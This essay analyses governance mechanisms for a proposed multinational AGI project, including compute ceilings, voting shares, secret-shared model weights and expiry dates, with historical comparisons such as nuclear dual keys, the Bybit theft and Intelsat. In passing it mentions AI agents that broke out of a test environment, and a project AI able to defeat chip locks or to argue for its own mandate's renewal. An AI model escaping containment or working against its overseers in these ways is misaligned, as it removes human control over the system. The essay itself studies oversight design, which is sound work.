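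The comparison with phones is still weaker than it looks, because a phone's lock has to stop a thief, while a lock on a joint project's chips would have to stop a government that had the building, the chips, and as many engineers as it wanted. The lock might also have to withstand the project's own AI. That AI would be much more capable than the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, and a lock that people designed and tested without superhuman help might not hold against it. Members could reduce this risk by inspecting the chips at random, which Buterin also suggests, and by treating any sign of tampering as a breach.

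Chips sold before the rule would have no such lock, but their share of the total would shrink fast if compute grows quickly. Suppose every new industrial chip has the component from a certain date and total compute grows fivefold a year. The old chips would make up a fifth of the total after one year and 4% after two. Withholding the signatures would then stop about 96% of industrial compute, which is within Buterin's target. If compute only doubled each year, the old chips would still be a quarter of the total after two years and would take more than three years to fall to a tenth. Either way, governments would have to agree on the component well before the emergency.

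### A ceiling on training compute

The simplest limit is a ceiling on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. MacAskill's draft sets it at 10<sup>27</sup>. Aguirre proposes the same number, which was more than anyone had used for a single system when he wrote in March 2025. He also proposes a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on running a model, because a ceiling on training alone would let a developer run a finished model at any speed. At that limit, hardware would take about 116 days to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

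People have to decide which computation counts towards such a ceiling, although they don't have to assess a model's safety to apply it. For example, if a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, they have to decide whether the compute used for the large model counts too. Aguirre would have a standards organisation settle such questions in detail before the rule applied. Developers would report totals of 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, at first as good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Experts would therefore make most of the judgements once, when they wrote the definition, without pressure from a particular project. A developer with superhuman AI might still find useful computation that the definition missed, so the experts would have to update the definition.

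Buterin is sceptical of such thresholds. He supported the purpose of SB 1047, a California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, but concluded that it was too closely fitted to the technology of its time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a model close to the state of the art for a reported $6 million. Newer models had also begun to do more of their computation while answering questions, which a limit on training does not cover. Aguirre's ceiling addresses part of this objection because it applies to all the compute that goes into a model's output, but it doesn't address the fall in the compute needed for a given ability.

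Aguirre acknowledges this. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would allow much more capable systems every year. To keep allowing only what it allowed at the start, it would have to fall like this:

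| Years after the start | Ceiling that allows the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>25</sup> |

After five years, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which Aguirre would only begin to require reports, could produce a system as capable as the largest run allowed at the start. The rate for language models could be higher or lower than the rate for image recognition, and much higher if AI does the research. Forethought mentions a possible intelligence explosion in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient in a year. The ceiling would then have to fall from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> within that year to keep the same limit on capability.

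#### Who may move the ceiling

A fixed ceiling on computing power becomes outdated, so every serious proposal lets somebody change it. Aguirre makes his caps "adjustable as appropriate". MacAskill's draft leaves the threshold to the organisation itself, which may change it as people learn more about AI and as algorithms improve.

This would give the project a lot of power over others and restrain it very little. The threshold in the draft applies to members who want to train AI outside the project. To exceed it, a member needs approval and must accept oversight to verify that its model will not become able to automate much of AI research. Here the project is the overseer and has the more capable AI, so the capability gap favours the overseer. The draft sets no fixed ceiling on the project's own training runs. They would follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments that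 usually become stricter as models become more capable. The members would have to agree on this policy by a two-thirds vote.

A ceiling that restrained the project would have to be in the treaty and apply to the project by name. A permanent ceiling would soon be too loose, because algorithms would improve. If the members let the project adjust it, they would be trusting the organisation they wanted to restrain. If they adjusted it themselves, they would need to know how quickly algorithms were improving. The project would know this much better, and would have a reason to understate the pace.

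One way to reduce the problem is to have the ceiling fall automatically, for example by a factor of 2.5 each year, unless the members vote to keep or raise it. The members would then have to make a judgement only when considering whether to relax the limit, and the project would have to persuade them to do so. If the ceiling fell too quickly, it would block some useful training runs, but the members could correct that later. If it fell too slowly, the project might build something dangerous before anyone noticed that the limit was too loose. It is therefore safer to err towards a fast schedule, though this also creates more occasions on which an impatient government or a persuasive safety case might lead the members to grant an exception.

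A lower ceiling restricts only new training. People can keep running and copying models that the project has already trained, and can combine them with better tools. To restrain those models, the members would need a limit on how fast AI runs or a way to stop the chips.

The ceiling also cannot keep falling for ever. At 10<sup>27</sup> operations, it affects a few companies that can run about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for four months. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a thousand of these chips could reach it in the same time, a number that many companies and universities could obtain. Hardware also gets cheaper, by about 30% a year for a given performance according to Aguirre. As the ceiling fell, enforcing it would mean watching more and more organisations, and eventually ordinary computer users. Compute would then lose the advantage that made it attractive to limit.

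## Splitting the authority to decide

Permission rules and stop rules both split the authority to decide. Under a permission rule, an act goes ahead only if enough parties agree to it. For example, the members of a joint project might have to vote before anyone raised a compute ceiling. Under a stop rule, an act goes ahead or continues unless someone intervenes. For example, each founder of Intelsat for AGI could switch off its data centres.

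Suppose nine governments run a project, and releasing a model takes the agreement of six. Any four can then block the release by refusing. In general, if k of n parties must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can block. Requiring all nine to agree therefore gives each government a veto. So does a rule that the release goes ahead unless a government objects, but the two rules differ when a government does nothing. A government that is distracted or still reading the documents blocks the release under the first rule but not under the second.

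Requiring permission suits irreversible acts that begin at a definite moment, such as publishing model weights. It does not suit continuous work, because nine governments cannot approve every step that a thousand AI agents take in an afternoon. For that, the founders need a way to stop work already under way.

### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's draft treaty ties votes to equity, meaning shares in the organisation.

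| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill accepts this because it makes the plan more attractive to Washington and lets the project decide quickly. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that builds the AGI, constraining its model specification, deploying a model, releasing weights, enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could probably order the run that troubled the inspectors by its own vote, provided the run complied with the project's responsible scaling policy.

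If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to make a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15 points between them, so the United States would need the votes of all eight, or some votes from other countries.

However, companies that buy equity get a share of the profits and no vote, and the draft leaves open whether their shares still count towards the total. Suppose that companies bought the whole 23% and that only voting equity counted. The American share of the vote would be

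52 / (100 − 23) = 52/77 = 67.5%,

which is just over two thirds. The United States could then make every major decision without a single ally, and because amending the treaty is a major decision, it could also rewrite the other safeguards.

The result is sensitive to small changes. If other countries bought more than one of the 23 points, the American share would fall below two thirds, though one or two small allies would often make up the difference. But the 10% for countries in good standing may carry no votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of those countries would not be members. The American share would then be 52/67, or 78%. The 52/77 figure could also apply on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares did not count.

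In the summary of the plan that Forethought published with the draft treaty, a major decision also needs agreement from two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). This closes the gap, because the United States would have to persuade five other founders however much equity it held. The draft treaty omits this condition. That may be an oversight, since the draft is only a sketch, but the treaty would bind the governments and the summary would not.

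If the United States broke the treaty, the other members could not win a vote to enforce it under either version. Enforcement is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the equity, and together they hold at most 48%. A better draft would exclude a government from votes on its own compliance. Even then, winning a vote may not be enough against a stronger party, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. The other founders would have to rely on measures that need no vote, such as the data-centre switches.

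### Weights that six governments must unlock

Splitting the model weights, as the plan proposes, does not require a vote count either. If it is technically feasible, MacAskill would have the project encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

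In the simplest version, any two participants can recover the secret, however many participants there are. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a straight line that has height 7 at position 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each participant one point on it. The first three participants get the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two can draw the line through their points and read off the height at position 0. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can have any height at position 0.

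A six-of-nine scheme works the same way but uses a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime, so that five shares rule out no possible secret. Splitting the short key that decrypts the weights would be easier than splitting the enormous weights file.

This quorum counts each government equally, whatever its equity. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, but six of the other founders could unlock them without the United States. Nobody has to interpret a treaty to apply the rule, because fewer than six shares do not produce the key. A spy would have to steal shares from six governments to get it. The threshold also creates a danger, since four founders that refused, or lost their shares, would lock everyone else out.

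The main weakness is that a model must be decrypted before anyone can use it. During training, the weights are stored in readable form on the project's machines and change constantly, so there is no finished model to encrypt. A model that serves customers all day must also stay decrypted, and half of the project's compute would be in the United States. A host that seized a data centre might copy the weights from the machines. Chips that decrypt the weights internally and never release them would help, as long as they could withstand the host's engineers. Without such chips, the quorum protects only models in storage, and the founders cannot take back their permission once someone has a readable copy.

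### Nine judgements or one

Splitting authority can protect members from each other and from mistakes. How well it guards against mistakes depends on how many people look at the question separately.

Suppose nine governments can each stop the project, and each has a 0.2 chance of spotting a particular danger. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.87. But if all nine rely on the same briefing, they spot the danger together or miss it together, and the probability is still 0.2.

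Letting any one government stop the project also produces more wrong stops. If each of the nine governments wrongly stops a harmless plan 2% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 17% of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>). A project that submitted fifty safety cases a year would face about eight wrong stops a year from honest mistakes alone. If one plan in a hundred were dangerous, there would be about nineteen wrong stops for every right one. The founders might soon press each other not to use the power.

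The founders could reduce the number of wrong stops by requiring more than one objection. The table uses the same two probabilities and assumes independence.

| Objections needed to block | Chance of blocking a dangerous plan | Chance of blocking a harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all nine must agree) | 87% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.06% |
| 4 (six of nine must agree) | 9% | 0.002% |

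With a six-of-nine rule, the group would catch the danger 9% of the time, while a single government would catch it 20% of the time. Intelsat for AGI would also let the United States block a major decision with its own votes, and that veto alone raises the group's chance to about 25%. A six-of-nine rule beats a single overseer only if each government spots more than about a third of the dangers, which outmatched governments may not manage. The rule does better against a corrupt or reckless member, who must win over five others. Founders worried mainly about each other might choose six of nine, while founders worried about the project itself should let a small number of objections stop a decision, and should keep stops short so that wrong ones do less harm.

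None of these probabilities were measured, and real governments would be partly independent at best. Five of the nine founders already share intelligence. If those five always reached the same judgement and the other four judged separately, there would be five independent judgements, and the chance that somebody spotted the danger would fall from 87% to 67%.

Faster reporting can also reduce independence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling emergency reports on CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. In a joint project, a similar channel would warn all nine governments in time to act, but if it were their only source, they would all depend on whoever wrote the message.

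Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a purely American project uses both kinds of rule. The project would have to make a positive case for safety at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage, and either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency pause between checkpoints. Staff who work with the models every day do not need a briefing from the project, so they would add a judgement that nine governments reading the same document could not provide. A dissent channel would also let workers raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative.

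### Nuclear keys

Armed forces have split authority over nuclear weapons for decades. In American missile silos, two people must turn separate keys at nearly the same time. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Turning a key takes little understanding, but most work on nuclear weapons takes more. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at almost any operation with a weapon. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so someone who cannot tell whether the other is doing the work properly does not qualify. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires them to act at once to stop any such procedure. Leaving one person alone with a chance to tamper counts as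 a violation, even if nothing happens.

On 30 August 2007 a bomber flew from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, with nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. Minot had changed which missiles it planned to send, but the crews' daily work documents still listed the old set, and nobody had removed the warheads from six of those missiles. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and three further groups that should have checked them did not follow the procedure either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that an officer on the aircraft looked only at the half of the missiles that were harmless. The bomber sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

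If each of four independent checks missed one error in ten, all four would miss only one in ten thousand. But at Minot each group could assume that the one before had checked, and crews had got used to taking shortcuts. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but crews had started hitching the trailer to a tow vehicle during the check. Some did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it. The Defense Science Board also found that the base had stopped recording serial numbers and signatures each time a bomber weapon passed from one crew to the next.

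Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted sixty American Thor nuclear missiles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government had a physical veto. The two officers received their orders through separate chains of command. Each government only had to decide whether it wanted to launch, and didn't need to know how the other had reached its decision.

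The dual key was less reliable in practice than in principle. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the U.S. Air Force then had to fix the fault in all the missiles. One former launch officer called finding ways round the dual key "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. The vetoes were also unequal. Only one American took part in each launch, so British crews might conceivably have armed a missile without him, while the Americans could hardly have launched one without the British. Pressure to shorten launch preparation weakened the arrangement further. A missile took 24 hours or more to prepare if its warhead was in storage, but 15 minutes if the warhead was attached, and in May 1960 officials decided to attach the warheads permanently. Twigge and Scott quote a warning to the American secretary of state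 that a single firing key was the only real control the United States had left.

Elsewhere in NATO, American custody sometimes depended on one guard. The State Department's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes two armed aircraft inside a fence with one American serviceman, and concludes that the allied force could have taken off with the weapons if it had wanted to. A declassified paper published by the National Security Archive reports that a congressional committee considered this kind of custody "fictional". According to another document from the archive, a congressional subcommittee inspected NATO sites and recommended electronic devices to improve custody. These devices, which officials called permissive links, kept a weapon from working until someone supplied a code.

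A paper on the links, also at the National Security Archive, lists four aims in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was stopping one disturbed individual, then meeting the legal requirements for American control, then preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis. The hardest was keeping a weapon from working after an organised group or a foreign power seized it. The founders of a joint project would face the same problem if the host took over a data centre. Splitting a key between governments is a much better defence than posting a guard, but only while the weights remain encrypted.

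### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has had less trouble. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an address, and the chain of signatures starts from one key, the root key signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, manages this key.

IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, to its affiliate PTI, which performs IANA's work, or to Verisign, which prepares the list of keys for them to sign. They usually meet four times a year to sign the working keys that will protect the system for the following three months. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the 58th meeting in July 2025.

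Verisign sends the list a month or two ahead, and outside auditors and staff from both organisations watch the signing (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, logs and photographs, so outsiders can check the ceremonies afterwards.

The officers rarely face a hard decision. The request has the same form every quarter, and they can compare it with a script before they turn their keys. They don't have to consider whether signing is a good idea, because the internet needs the signatures. The quorum exists to prevent misuse of the key. A joint project could copy the ceremony closely for moving encrypted weights between vaults, but requests to run a new model would differ each time, and the officers would have to decide whether the model was safe.

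### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its money in a wallet that needed three signatures to release anything. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that six people could sign. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, and North Korean hackers took more than $1.4 billion.

The thieves did not need to steal any of the signers' keys. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened:

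1. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the service that Bybit used to collect signatures, and altered the code of its website.
2. The altered code behaved normally for other customers and became active only when Bybit was about to move money from this wallet.
3. The website showed each signer the intended transfer but sent a different request to the device that held the signer's key.
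4. After the signer approved, the code put the original details back, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. With three signatures, the attackers replaced the program that controlled the wallet with their own and emptied it.

Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that the altered code had probably been on the website for two days. All three signers relied on that website to see what they were signing, so their approvals were close to a single judgement. They could also have checked the full details on the devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without doing so. Checking might not have been enough. Rivas and colleagues note that the two requests looked slightly different but consisted of data that people cannot easily read.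 The clearest warning sign was an unusual type of operation, which Bybit had used legitimately about a month earlier.

The keys worked as designed. Bybit's signers had the authority to refuse, and probably would have if they had understood the request. A key-holder who cannot understand a request is back in the position of a reviewer. She depends on what the organisation shows her, as did the inspectors who could not follow the safety case. She may be worse off, since the inspectors had three weeks and she may have only a screen and a few minutes.

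### Requests that key-holders can understand

Suppose the joint project asks six founders to unlock a model for a two-week safety evaluation. The founders need to know whether the request is really for that model, on the stated machines, for two weeks, and whether running the model is wise.

The founders can do a good deal about the first problem. Each could build its own device for displaying requests, with its own engineers, so that an attacker would have to defeat six different systems. The devices could refuse anything except a few simple operations, such as unlocking a named file on listed machines until a set date. Rivas and colleagues recommend something similar for Bybit, which used a general-purpose wallet when a narrower one would have produced requests people could read. They also suggest automatically checking each transaction against preset rules. For the project, such a rule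 might confine weights to approved data centres, even if all six governments carelessly signed a request to send them elsewhere.

Better displays do not help with the second problem. If the six governments cannot judge the safety case, their keys still prevent one government from running the model on its own. The keys may also give the governments more time, because collecting six approvals is slow and any four governments can refuse until they get an explanation. Governments that expected such requests could pay for separate advice and agree not to share their conclusions until each had reached its own. That would cost more than a joint briefing, and they would sometimes disagree for bad reasons, but without it nine key-holders might be no better than one at spotting a danger.

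## Expiry dates on a body's mandate

A key-holder who does not understand a request can refuse to sign it. A sunset clause lets the members of a joint project do the same with the whole project, because the project's mandate ends on a set date unless they agree to renew it.

Suppose any decision about the project's mandate takes six of nine governments. Without a sunset clause, the project continues until six vote to end it, so four governments that support it can keep it going. A sunset clause keeps the six-vote rule but ends the project unless six vote to renew it, so four that distrust it can stop it. An undecided or distracted government therefore helps the project's supporters when there is no sunset clause and its opponents when there is one.

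An expiry date matters most when a project outmatches its overseers. To end a mandate that has no expiry date, opponents usually have to convince others that the project has done something wrong, and they may be unable to if they cannot follow its work. At a renewal vote, they can withhold their support without proving wrongdoing. Overseers also need no special skill to tell when a mandate has expired.

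Deciding whether to renew is much harder, because the members would have to judge how the project had behaved and what it would do next. A sunset clause is therefore a structural limit that forces a review of conduct at a fixed time. The project would be well placed to win renewal, because its AI could prepare the case for it. Rost's model of an AI with limited public authority requires periodic reauthorisation, but he argues that democratic authorisation exists in name only once people can no longer meaningfully contest what the AI does.

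### What happens if nobody agrees

If a mandate's expiry date arrives without a renewal, a default takes effect. The body might close, the old rules might continue until new ones replace them, or a different set of rules might take over. The default affects the negotiations even if it never applies, because each side compares every offer with what it would have if the talks failed.

Suppose the United States and the other founders of Intelsat for AGI are negotiating permanent rules that would be worth 100 units to them in total. If the talks failed, the United States would be left with *a* units and the others with *b*. Suppose also that they share the gain from agreeing equally. The United States then ends up with

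a + (100 − a − b)/2 = 50 + (a − b)/2.

Its share depends only on how much better off it would be than the others if they reached no agreement. The table shows four possible defaults, with invented numbers.

| Default on expiry | Left with if talks fail (US / others) | Result if they agree (US / others) | Total lost if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules continue | 60 / 20 | 70 / 30 | 20 |
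| The treaty ends | 30 / 5 | 62.5 / 37.5 | 65 |
| The project stops all work | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 60 |
| Interim rules continue, but the American vote falls to 40% | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 20 |

If the interim rules continue, the United States keeps its majority and can wait. If the treaty ends, everybody loses, but the United States still has half of the project's data centres on its soil and a large AI industry. Stopping all work puts the two sides on an equal footing, but a failure to agree would be very damaging. The last default also puts them on an equal footing and does much less damage if the talks fail, because it removes the American advantage but keeps the project. Real governments would not split the gains so neatly, and the host might ignore a default it disliked.

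MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI is an interim arrangement with a deadline for replacing it, but it has no rule for what happens if the members miss that deadline. Definitive arrangements are due within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If the members missed the deadline, the United States could argue that the interim rules continued, while another founder could argue that they had ended.

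The voting rules make a deadlock quite likely. Amending the treaty takes two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any permanent arrangement. The others could usually block an American proposal too, if they voted together. Whichever side did better under the default would have little reason to compromise.

### How the first Intelsat replaced its rules

MacAskill took the idea of interim rules from the original Intelsat. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed its first agreement in August 1964. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, explained that satellite technology was developing too quickly to foresee what permanent rules should cover, so the members planned to renegotiate after about five years. Forethought gives a similar reason for interim rules on AGI, and adds that AI could help people design better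 ones. However, the project's own AI might provide much of that help, and the project would have an interest in the result.

The interim rules greatly favoured the United States. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists its share of the votes as 61%. New members could take no more than 17% between them, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 0.83 × 61 = 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would put the lower limit just under half.)

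Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members in addition to the American votes. For some of these decisions, including certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. Britain, with 8.4, could not quite complete the majority on its own. The sixty-day rule was itself a small default, because a deadlock shifted power towards the United States and its three non-European partners.

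The agreement also set a timetable for replacing itself. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it. The United States could therefore gain from delay, and according to Forethought it had wanted to extend the interim rules for as long as possible to make the most of its technological lead.

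The conference opened on 24 February 1969. In a draft for the American delegation dated the day before, COMSAT (1969) pointed out that the interim agreements didn't say when the new arrangements would count as in force, or what rights a member would have if it chose not to continue. It took the members three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia to agree on a text in May 1971.

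The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, just over three years late. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) records that entry into force required ratification by two thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas that determined votes. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept the interim rules in force by refusing to ratify, but it accepted a much weaker position.

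| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | 40% at most |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points | Four or more governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after COMSAT's contract ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through a set procedure |

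The second route for important decisions meant that the other governors could outvote the United States if nearly all of them agreed.

Forethought describes the change as a concession the United States made in return for a fast, favourable deal in 1964. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States cared most about the early decisions. By the time the permanent rules applied, it already had the kind of satellite system it wanted. It also needed foreign cooperation, since other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

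Intelsat's history is encouraging evidence that a powerful member can keep a promise to renegotiate, but that member had less to gain each year from breaking it. A leading state might behave differently if its advantage were growing. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away its later influence if AI increases its dominance over time.

### When the clock starts

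Intelsat's timetable used calendar dates, with an earlier start if the satellites were ready sooner. The five-year term for AGI starts from an event, and people may disagree about whether it has happened. MacAskill's draft has an expert committee settle the question if necessary, so the members would need a judgement about the project's most advanced system to know when the project's mandate expired.

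Forethought counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and notes that some people use the term for much less. Read literally, this includes physical work. So if robots were still too expensive to replace plumbers, the countdown to expiry would not have started, even if a system far outperformed every human researcher, programmer and lawyer and completely outmatched the inspectors.

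The draft also doesn't say who appoints the committee. If this counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the members by its own vote. The project would supply most of the evidence, and if the interim rules continued by default, its management would have reason to describe each new system as not quite AGI. The 2045 date limits the damage because nobody can dispute when it arrives, but if the members should have declared AGI in 2030 and never did, the interim rules would last until 2045 instead of 2035.

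Five years is also a long time for a technology that moves this fast. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled every four months. A system that could do one day's work at the start could do about 130 years' work after five years. If the length doubled only once a year, the system could do about six weeks' work. Such a trend might not continue, but the members would be choosing permanent rules for a very different project from the one they had joined.

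Even the talks could be too slow. Intelsat's talks took four years from the first conference to the new rules, enough time for twelve doublings at the faster pace. If the first project to build AGI gained the kind of power Forethought considers possible, the members might have nothing left to negotiate.

Much shorter terms would create other problems. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing because of a dispute, a project that needed renewing every year would have a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten years, compared with about 10% for one that needed renewing every five years. The members could also start renewing out of habit, as inspectors can start approving safety cases out of habit.

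The mandate could also expire when something the members can count reaches a set level, such as a tenfold increase in the project's total compute since the last renewal. At fivefold growth a year, that would take about 17 months, and if growth slowed, the project would have longer. Nobody would have to decide whether a system was AGI, but better algorithms could still make the project much more capable before the mandate expired.

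### Mandates that reached their date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. Congress created the power in 2008 and has always given it an expiry date, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). The agencies sometimes collect Americans' messages too, and members of both parties have pushed for years, without success, to require a warrant to search those messages. The deadlines regularly gave critics a chance to demand changes, and Congress adopted some reforms at the previous renewal, but for nearly two decades it renewed the power every time.

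The latest authorisation was due to end on 20 April 2026. After a five-year renewal failed to pass, Congress extended the authorisation by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). It later granted a second short extension. President Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator without national security experience, to run the country's intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats refused to extend the power again, and it lapsed on 12 June. Shutt describes this as the first missed deadline in nearly two decades in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

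The agencies could keep collecting, however. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and the law allows collection to continue until that approval ends, which would be in March 2027. In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction in Congress*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says that the programme "will not go dark". But Senator Chuck Grassley warned that lawsuits could interrupt it. Some telecommunications companies had indicated that they might stop cooperating if the authority lapsed. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides of the debate expected legal challenges by the companies to fail.

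This soft default made the lapse much less dangerous but also made it easier for Congress to let the date pass without an agreement. The dispute that stopped the negotiations was about an appointment, not surveillance. A member of a joint project could similarly refuse to renew until it got a concession on trade.

Congress also had to rely on the agencies for much of its evidence. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depends on Section 702. The White House also sent House Republicans documents in which the agencies argued that no other foreign intelligence power could match it. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Members deciding whether to renew a joint project would have the same difficulty, and by then their governments might depend on its AI for their briefings.

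The European Coal and Steel Community expired much more smoothly. Its founding treaty had a term of fifty years and ended on schedule in July 2002. The European Community, which had the same members, took over the remaining work and assets. Because the members had a successor ready, they had nothing to gain from holding out.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required its parties to extend it after 25 years, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In doing so, states without nuclear weapons gave up a regular chance to demand more disarmament in return for renewal, but they removed the risk that the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would lapse.

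The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how much a default can matter. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if any party to the deal reported a serious breach, they would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran even if most of the Council agreed with them. If restoring the sanctions had required a vote, either country could have vetoed it.

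The power to restore the sanctions was itself due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it in August, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. The approaching date gave the three European governments a reason to act while they still could. A member of a joint project might likewise use its switch shortly before losing the right to, even if it would otherwise have waited for better evidence.

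### The Roman dictatorship

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give one man nearly unlimited authority as dictator. He could hold the office for no more than six months, and he had to preserve the existing constitution. Rost retells the traditional story of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned.

According to Rost, the limit worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and could expect political consequences if he refused. Rost warns that emergency powers tend to expand and persist when any of these conditions weakens.

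Rome's checks on its dictators had weakened badly by the first century BC, when generals commanded armies that were more loyal to them than to the state. After winning a civil war, Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a time limit, and he resigned only because he chose to. Caesar, who had also won a civil war, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. Romans still knew about the rule limiting dictators to six months, but nobody could enforce it.

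An expiry date five years after AGI might come when the project or its host could already ignore it. The members would do better to schedule the first renewal for a time when they would still control things the project needed, such as new chips, electricity and keys to the stored weights. They could then insist on permanent rules for the later, more dangerous stages, instead of hoping that a much stronger project would agree to them afterwards.

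### Letting permissions expire and keeping safeguards

The treaty creating Intelsat for AGI, a proposed joint project, would authorise it to build very capable AI. The same treaty would limit training outside the project, divide the model weights and promise outsiders that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. If the whole treaty ended on one date, these protections would end along with the project's authority. A government that wanted to seize the project could block renewal and wait.

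The members would be most likely to disagree just after AI had become much more capable, because each would have more to gain or lose from the new rules. A race between former members would also be most dangerous then. Letting all the interim rules continue avoids a lapse, but it may leave the most powerful member with no reason to negotiate.

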